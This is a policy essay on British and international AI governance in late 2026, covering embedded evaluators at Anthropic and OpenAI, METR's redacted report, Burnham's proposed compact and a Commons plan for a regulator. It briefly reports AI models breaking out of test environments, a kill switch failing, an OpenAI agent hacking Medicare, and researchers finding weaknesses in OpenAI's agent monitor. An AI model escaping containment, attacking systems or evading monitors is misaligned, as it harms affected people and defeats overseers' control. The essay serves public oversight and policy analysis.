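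OpenAI's cooperation soon came into doubt as well. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. If the report is right, AISI's access depends on the US government as much as on the companies, and a promise from either company would not be enough to restore it. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he had been talking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

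### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Employees of AI companies also called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which does not bind their employers.

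OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also supported the call, while Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

Anthropic's development did not slow down in the following weeks. METR estimated that in October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. This did not break a promise, because Amodei had asked for a coordinated slowdown and had not committed Anthropic to slowing down alone. We would expect this from a company that has said it will not fall behind by stopping first.

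### Six outsiders with staff passes

On 15 October, Anthropic began to carry out its pledge on evaluators. It gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work.

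UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe the removals in general terms and say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. METR was the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

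METR's access is comparable to a bank inspector's, but the inspector works for an authority that can restrict the bank, while METR can only publish its findings. At Peach Bottom, the outside engineers' complaints led to a shutdown only after they reached the NRC. METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes one reason to be lenient. But the companies give it free use of their models, and it needs their goodwill to continue this kind of work.

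### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

On 30 November Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Byrne said the evidence was about how Anthropic uses AI to keep AI safe. He was almost certainly referring to the METR report of 5 November, which is mainly about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models.

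METR's researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and they interviewed about 15 staff. They estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though they stressed that the 80% figure was very uncertain. In informal polls, employees said that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

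METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Under the project's terms, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR could still say what access it had received and whether a conclusion depended on missing material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

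Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR.

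The second reason is plausible, since a list of the techniques that save the most research time would be useful to any competitor. But Anthropic would also have a commercial motive to keep that list secret, and only people who have read the full report can judge whether the company removed more than it needed to. A government body could read the report in confidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena it.

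The missing evidence matters because Anthropic's policy treats a dramatic acceleration of AI research as a danger threshold. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

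He also said that the project had begun before the embedded evaluator arrangement and was separate from it. The terms for embedded evaluators are stricter on Anthropic, but the company may be able to stretch the exception for details of how its models work to cover much of what it cut in November. METR's first reports under the October terms will therefore be a good test of the arrangement.

### OpenAI's narrower version

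OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's tests of how models behave after training, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models while they train.

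Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

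In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised in September. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic, whose evaluators have nearly the same access as employees, but OpenAI gives each group only the access its assessment requires. The criticism seems right on the published terms, although OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase and it may lead to something broader.

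Even limited access can be useful. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. The rule on employee interviews is more worrying, because the worst facts about the Peach Bottom nuclear plant came from interviews the company tried to withhold.

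### The White House accord

OpenAI also presents its pilot as a way of meeting the White House accord of 29 September, which it signed along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord makes the companies and their outside auditors responsible for checking compliance, though Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

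An auditor could make the accord useful by testing whether the controls restrain a model, whereas Responsible Care's auditors only certified procedures.

| Promise | Who checks it | What follows a breach | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised policy, February | Anthropic, with outside reviews of its risk reports | Public criticism | METR had faulted parts of the February and August reports |
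| Employees' letter | Nobody | Nothing, since it binds no company | Action depends on employers |
| Amodei's call for a slower pace | Nobody | Nothing, since no company has promised a set pace | METR found Anthropic still accelerating in October |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR, from inside | METR can publish; no legal penalty | Under way since 15 October |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Four outside groups, within agreed limits | They can publish, subject to redactions; no legal penalty | Pilot announced on 16 November, with less access than Altman pledged |
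| White House accord | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | No legal penalty | OpenAI counts its pilot towards it |

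## The British prime minister's case for working with the companies, September to December 2026

None of the promises that AI companies made in 2026 gave the British government a right to examine a model. Andy Burnham wants an international agreement under which developers would be open about risks and let independent experts check their work. He came to the subject late. When he took office in July, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expected him to struggle to balance domestic priorities against a worsening international situation. The Financial Times later described AI as "largely peripheral" for him at that stage, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

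In September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about the report that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The expert in the title is Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who had put the chance of AI threatening human survival within ten years at more than 10%. Stanciuc reports that on the eve of the UN General Assembly in New York, Burnham told reporters that warnings from knowledgeable people had made him think again, though he did not want to become a "doom-monger".

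### From New York to the Liaison Committee

In *PM speech at UNGA* (22 September 2026), Burnham said that "fundamental decisions on this technology are too important to be left to chance" and that elected governments must take them. He promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", which would secure transparency and access and make AI development safe.

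He also described AISI as "working hand in glove with the US and the leading labs". This overstated the cooperation, since news had broken about two weeks earlier that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1.

On 30 November he went further before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He told them to see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, named after the city that will host the G20 summit in November 2027. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that he acknowledged the world could not wait until then to act.

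A cyberattack the week before had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham told the MPs that AI had helped the attackers. His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, and that investigations were continuing. Burnham also told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That increase is hard to interpret without the totals, and some of it may reflect better detection.

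### AISI's letter

Burnham's main evidence, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), was about a different danger. In the letter, dated 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. At the extreme, AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

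The business magazine Inc. Russia summarised the figures behind this. In August, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had not yet recorded a case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents whose daily output equalled nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

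This can become dangerous without full automation. Six working days are 48 hours of work, so a researcher who spent eight hours checking it would have ten minutes for each hour of work. AISI expects companies to hand more of the checking to other AI systems as the volume grows. Any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

The directors also said progress might slow because companies could run short of computing power or new training data, and because models are still poor at interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures were the developers' own estimates. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled provides some outside support, although METR also relied on the company's data.

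The directors wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. That is a good reason to find out whether the techniques are adequate before companies rely on them, but it isn't evidence that they will fail, and it is a weaker reason to believe any particular date for a crisis. Burnham was less guarded than the directors were in their letter when he told MPs that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to AISI, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own comment.

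### Why the argument leads to the companies

The claim that governments must work with the developers is an inference from what Burnham said, not a quotation. He did not make a formal argument, but his case is fairly coherent.

The prime minister's case begins with the fact that the companies hold some of the evidence the government needs. AISI can measure some dangers by testing models itself. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February every five months or less. But testing a finished model would not show how much of OpenAI's research its agents do, so AISI needed the companies' records for that. Companies also use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never sell some of them, so an institute that waits for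 release will test them late or not at all.

Burnham had reason at the time to think the companies would cooperate. He told the committee that some people in the industry believed "intervention is needed" because progress was accelerating without guardrails. He had talked to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, and his office said on 30 November that he would speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the coming days.

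"Intervention" could mean a law, a treaty or more public money for testing, and a company may favour the version that burdens its rivals most. DuPont supported a treaty on CFCs partly for that reason, but the treaty was still a good one. Rishi Sunak, when he was prime minister, also heard about the urgency from the people building the technology. He recalled that when he met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in 2023, the pace of development "was surprising even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It would be a mistake to dismiss such warnings as advertising, because although executives have a commercial interest in making their products sound powerful, they also invite regulation when they call them dangerous.

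Another reason for Britain to seek cooperation is that the companies behind most leading models are outside UK jurisdiction, according to the Commons business committee. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is headquartered in London, but its parent company is American.

Finally, Burnham thinks Britain is well placed to bring everyone together. He told the UN that Britain was America's closest ally, had deep ties with the European Union and worked with China, India and Brazil. He told MPs that the UK had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and credited Sunak with founding AISI, which he called a global asset.

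Burnham also insists that elected governments must shape the technology. That is compatible with working with the companies if they supply the knowledge and governments make the decisions. The Montreal Protocol worked this way, with company engineers on the technical panels and governments setting the limits. But a government could ban CFC production at home, and a producer that disagreed had to stop. Burnham has asked AI companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but his published plan includes no further step if a company declines.

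### Four principles and six tasks

Burnham gave the committee four principles, and his office published them the same day as "guardrails".

The first principle is control. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is transparency. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. The third is independent verification, which lets outside experts check how developers manage those risks. Burnham suggested to the MPs that these experts might be embedded in the companies, but the published version leaves this out. The last principle is public benefit. AI should be "built for science and medicine" and kept away from bad actors.

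| Task | Closest principle | Who would do it under the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Control and public benefit | Unassigned; no level of risk is named as too high |
| Getting access | Independent verification, which implies it | Unassigned; no company has to grant access |
| Checking claims | Independent verification | Independent experts, with no rule on who chooses or pays them |
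| Reporting incidents | Transparency | Developers, with no deadline |
| Stopping dangerous activity | Control | Unassigned; "we" can step in, but the text names no authority |
| Penalising breaches | None | Unassigned |

Only two tasks have someone to do them. Access has also become less prominent since Burnham named it alongside transparency at the UN in September.

The wording leaves room for another case like Mythos 5.1, because Britain could sign the compact and still not see the next model. Anthropic could say that independent experts in America had been able to check its work, and the third principle would allow that, since it doesn't require access for any government's own experts.

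Vague principles can be a sensible way to start a negotiation, and more detail should follow. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Inc. Russia describes draft voluntary standards for the industry on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research and managing risk. These standards could settle what a company should disclose and how soon. Because they are voluntary, they would not give anyone the power to stop a training run or punish a company that ignored them.

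### How far 2008 is a precedent

Burnham's precedent is the response to the financial crisis. He told the UN that governments had moved quickly, "in the G20 and smaller groups", to agree on principles that each country put into practice in its own way, and that "it worked". It largely did for bank capital, but other reforms took much longer.

The G20 is a sensible place to try again because the United States and China are both members, and their companies develop most of the leading models. The Financial Stability Board proved useful without its own inspectors or legal powers. AI also has a smaller group, the network of testing institutes.

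But in 2008 governments already had shared capital standards and legal powers over banks, and they were suffering heavy losses from one another's mistakes. They have much less of this for AI. The attack on Hugging Face and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare system crossed borders, but they cost other governments far less than the bank rescues did. Many banks also needed public money to survive, which gave governments bargaining power that they do not have over AI companies with plenty of private investors.

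The timetable is slower than in 2008–09 as well. Less than seven months passed between the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the London summit of April 2009, while Burnham's UN speech came about 14 months before the Manchester summit. If AISI's trend continued, with the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete doubling every five months, those tasks would be about seven times as long by the summit. The trend may not continue, but it explains why Burnham doesn't want to wait.

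Letting each country implement the principles in its own way could also cause more problems with AI than it did with banks. Canada, the EU and the United States have all departed from the agreed limit on banks' use of their own models. A weakly supervised bank can hurt foreigners, as Icesave did, but usually only if they do business with it. An AI agent from a country with lax rules can attack someone in a country with strict ones who has never dealt with its developer. The comparison with 2008 therefore supports Burnham's choice of forum more than his confidence in the method.

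### What other governments want

Hours before Burnham spoke at the UN, President Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence", according to The Journal (2026). Trump accepted that the technology brought challenges but again called the alarm a "hoax". Earlier in September he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

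Associated Press (2026) reports that the American counterpart of AISI, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10m a year, an eighth of AISI's budget. This gives Burnham an opening to offer expertise, instead of rules, to the government with the most power over the companies. He had said he would reassure Trump that Britain was taking a measured approach, and in his speech he announced a partnership with the United States on using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

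Another obstacle was that G20 members had just endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise countries against creating new AI regulators. A compact that depended on such regulators would require them to reverse that position within little more than a year.

Other governments want to go further than Burnham. On 21 September Norway and Finland launched an appeal for international control of AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. The Journal reports that the leaders of these mostly European countries asked for binding safety measures. China and the United States did not endorse the appeal. Burnham welcomed Norway's initiative and said the G20 work would bring such efforts together, although Norway is not a G20 member.

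Few of the leading developers are based in the countries that joined. A treaty among those countries would leave most frontier models under other governments' rules, but it could still restrict what companies sell in the member countries, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs.

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also told the UN that countries should put aside their differences on problems such as AI. His speech came a day after the news that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, according to The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026). The UN, which has its own talks on AI, held a first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July and plans a second in New York in May 2027, six months before the Manchester summit, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

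The United States and China are also talking to each other. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The channel could help in an emergency, such as an attack by one country's AI agents on the other's networks. But it covers only incident reporting between governments and places no obligations on the companies.

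### How much leverage Britain has

An Associated Press report carried by Mint said Burnham would find it even harder to get technology companies to sign up than to persuade other countries. The Week's roundup of views on his chances included Robert Booth, who wrote in The Guardian that Britain could position itself as a powerbroker, as Harold Macmillan did between Kennedy and Khrushchev, or as Gordon Brown tried to do in 2008. Macmillan and Brown had more to bargain with, because Britain had its own nuclear weapons in Macmillan's time and one of the world's main financial centres in Brown's. Burnham also has to persuade two governments that have already opened talks without a broker.

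Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it reflected poorly on Burnham that he had taken so long to become concerned, but saw a real chance to gain leverage. He suggested that Britain build on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and greatly expand its data centres. More computing power would help, but new data centres would probably not be ready in time for the Manchester summit. Building on open-weight models conflicts with Burnham's fourth principle, because developers cannot keep such models from bad actors.

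Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should not need the companies' permission to look inside their models, and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. In the compliance condition, F would then be the company's British revenue, say 3% of its sales. A company might give up that revenue rather than hand over information that could help a rival. British hospitals and businesses would then lose the model, a risk that a polite request does not carry. Companies would find transparency much harder to refuse if Germany, Canada and the other countries behind the Norwegian and Finnish appeal required it together.

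AISI may be Britain's best asset. Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries, and the latest budget put another £500m into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. If a dozen governments agreed to accept AISI's findings, a developer could submit a model once instead of 12 times, which would give it a commercial reason to cooperate. The arrangement would have to avoid the weakness in mutual recognition that the 737 MAX exposed, and Washington would have to let American companies hand over their models.

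## Voluntary cooperation or legal powers: the dispute of autumn 2026

Burnham's plan includes no further step if a company refuses to cooperate. Twelve days before he presented it to MPs, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a new law and a regulator that could stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. The government had not said whether it agreed, and the companies disagreed with one another.

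### What MPs heard in October

In September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta what it might ask them, including whether a developer should decide for itself which of its models need independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). On the afternoon of 13 October it questioned critics, companies and officials.

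Daniel Kokotajlo is the first witness listed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). He left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing valuable shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI later dropped such terms. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reports that former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. People who resign over safety are not a representative sample of a company's staff, but MPs can check what they say about contracts by reading the contracts.

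The companies then disagreed over how they should be regulated. Anthropic's Liam Booth-Smith said the rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's Owen Larter would not endorse a binding framework and said his company's priority was standards, while Rob Sherman of Meta pointed to Britain's existing sector regulators, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, was not neutral. He said he had wanted to expose these differences and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted.

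The officials' evidence did not depend on his motives. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model that AISI thought dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for the moment.

OpenAI and Anthropic said they would act on a British warning. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Duff Gordon said OpenAI could halt a model's training or release, and Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if AISI or the intelligence services had convincing evidence against it. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Duff Gordon cited the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. These assurances are useful, but the company would still decide whether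 the evidence was convincing.

### A regulator that can say no

The committee published its report on 18 November and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The table lists the ten gaps the committee identified alongside the remedies that SCL describes.

| Gap | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm | Ministers decide, using AISI's technical evidence |
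| No statutory access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems must give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent verification | The regulator can require it |
| Weak controls on training and internal use | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| No required evidence of safety before release | Developers must substantiate their claims, and reassess after major changes |
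| No mandatory incident reporting | A legal duty to report |
| No power to stop | The regulator can delay or ban a release, or suspend a service |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Cooperation with other countries on high-risk releases, alongside the regulator's power to prohibit |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Clearer responsibility along the supply chain, and routes to compensation |
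| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

If AISI found today that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it could warn the developer and advise ministers. Under the committee's scheme, ministers would already have set a limit on such help, and the regulator could order an independent check of the safeguards and delay the release until they worked.

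The powers would also cover development, which is sensible because a model can do harm, or discover something harmful, before release. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but a law that applied only after release would not have covered the discovery.

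The committee also argues that safeguards would help the economy, because people will not use AI they don't trust. It calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400bn larger after ten years, based on the top of a wide range of productivity estimates. The calculation does not estimate how much of that gain depends on regulation.

Another parliamentary committee had asked for a law two months earlier. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers could too easily pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. It recommended a regulator for the whole supply chain, with power to write codes of practice and impose sanctions, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* explains. That regulator would spend much of its time on problems such as biased hiring software. Judging whether a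 frontier model could escape its developer's control takes different skills, and one new body might struggle to recruit for both jobs.

### The government keeps its options open

On 23 September, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had already replied to an earlier letter from Byrne. Narayan (2026) denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. He said he had instead set out the government's approach in a Times article, and he enclosed a copy. He promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

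This was at least more open than the government's position in January. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the government told the House of Lords that month that existing regulators would oversee AI, informed by AISI's findings. In a June debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer said Britain was hesitating because it feared impeding growth and saw Europe as a warning. The peer also noted that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but not on AI safety.

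After the October hearing, Byrne complained in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". Burnham's new cabinet committee may settle both questions. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, Burnham told MPs that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee's report, so the formal reply would be due in mid-January 2027.

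### Ban it, or leave it alone

Some MPs think testing and licensing would not be enough. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill would also let the government restrict "precursors" and have Britain lead an international coalition for a worldwide ban. Parliament scheduled its second reading for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one lacked government support.

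A regulator needs a test it can trust before it can approve a model, and AISI's directors have said there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. By this argument, a ban is right until such evidence exists. The argument is serious, even though the bill is unlikely to pass.

The bill covers any AI system capable of causing serious damage to the UK's security. This definition avoids a debate about what intelligence is, but it is a problem because a court might decide that a model already in use meets it. Booth-Smith told MPs, for example, that Anthropic's Mythos was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. A British ban would also not affect most development, which happens elsewhere.

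At the other extreme, President Trump's administration wants the industry to supervise itself. Founders and investors at a San Francisco event said that a hands-off government would bring higher profits to companies building AI for defence and security (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026). The prospect of higher profits explains their support but is not evidence that the policy is safe. Trump himself argues that rules would slow America down in its race with China.

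Mark Zuckerberg has a better argument, that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace. A company whose model attacks its customers will lose them. These incentives are real, but they did not prevent models from breaking out of test environments. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed such breakouts by the end of September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). In one incident on 20 September, an automatic kill switch failed and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it.

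Opponents of new rules can also argue that governments usually wait until they understand a technology's harms. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) gives several examples. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission five years after the 1929 crash, and coal dust in mines came under federal oversight only in 1969, about a century after doctors identified black lung. Waiting let regulators understand the harms before acting, but the delay hurt miners.

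### What the companies want from the law

By July, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but differed over the US government's role. Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Three weeks later, OpenAI signed the voluntary White House accord.

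The most detailed request came on 30 November, the day Burnham spoke to the Liaison Committee. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), describes the second part of Amodei's essay. He suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government have authority to block training or releases. He wrote that the only way to make every company comply was "to mandate it in law".

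On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company would have to prove that its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis backed Burnham's plan for a global agreement but said he wanted to work with governments to "get this balance right". That commits Google DeepMind to much less than Amodei's proposals would.

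Amodei's plan assigns most of the six tasks, including getting access and stopping dangerous activity, which Burnham assigned to no one. On those two tasks, the head of an AI company asked for more state power than the British prime minister did.

### Sincere concern and a bigger moat

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs and that the scheme would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves.

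Sacks's objection is partly right. If compliance costs $20m a year, a company with $20bn in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with $50m spends 40%. But a law can exempt small companies. California's frontier AI act reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500m, for whom $20m would be at most 4% of revenue. The objection therefore supports setting a threshold much more than it supports having no law.

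The proposed wait could also help the leader. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and a rival finishes an equally good one in March. With a 90-day wait, the first can start using its model for research in April and the second in June. Both lose three months, and the leader keeps its two-month lead, but it gives up some of the advantage that its better research tool would have brought.

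Anthropic has acted on its concern by delaying the next stage of development of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. But the company is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites reports that it has committed at least $518bn to computing over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. On those figures, Anthropic would owe roughly $41bn a year even during a pause.

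Those commitments make a voluntary pause less credible, but they also explain why a sincere executive might want the law to impose one on everybody. Altman's position is more mixed. He told Politico in October that he favoured a "lighter touch" and that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits. It is more useful for a lawmaker to see which duties a company still supports once they are drafted, and whether it lobbies for exceptions, than to settle what either man really believes.

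### Expertise and independence

Most people who can test a frontier model work for AI companies, used to work for them, or depend on them for access. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its status as a trusted and independent technical body. Researchers may also find it easier to join an advisory institute than one that prosecutes.

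The Commons committee accepted this and proposed a separate regulator. The danger is that the regulator would have lawyers but few people able to judge whether AISI was right, while AISI would still depend on the companies for much of its information. Delegated certification in aviation failed in a similar way when officials relied on Boeing to tell them what was new in its aircraft. A regulator would need at least a small technical staff of its own and the power to give AISI's testers access that no company could withdraw.

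Most private evaluators are small non-profits, and funding them is a problem. In a CNBC interview that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for their work. America's nuclear regulator recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it licenses. An AI regulator could charge developers in the same way and choose the evaluators itself, so that developers couldn't hire more lenient ones.

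### Speed and legal certainty

Unlike most statutes, a voluntary agreement can change within weeks. David Robinson, who recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks", but he thought self-policing was "no substitute for hard law". Such rapid development makes statutes go out of date, but it also gives governments less time to notice that a company has dropped its promise.

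The Tony Blair Institute suggests a narrow law that leaves technical details, such as thresholds and the form of reports, to later decisions. The EU's AI Act does something similar. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but lets the European Commission change that figure without a new act.

Parliament gives up some control when it lets ministers or a regulator fill in the details of a law. A company planning a training run may also dislike this, because the threshold could change before the run ends. But these drawbacks seem smaller than the one Sunak worried about in 2023, that a statute would soon be out of date. The act could contain the duty to give access and leave the test methods to a code.

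### Candour and compulsion

OpenAI let AISI test Astra with its cybersecurity filters switched off, although no British law required this. Supporters of voluntary cooperation argue that people show an inspector they trust more than the rules require, but that fear of a penalty makes them turn to their lawyers. The nuclear industry made the same argument for keeping INPO's evaluations confidential.

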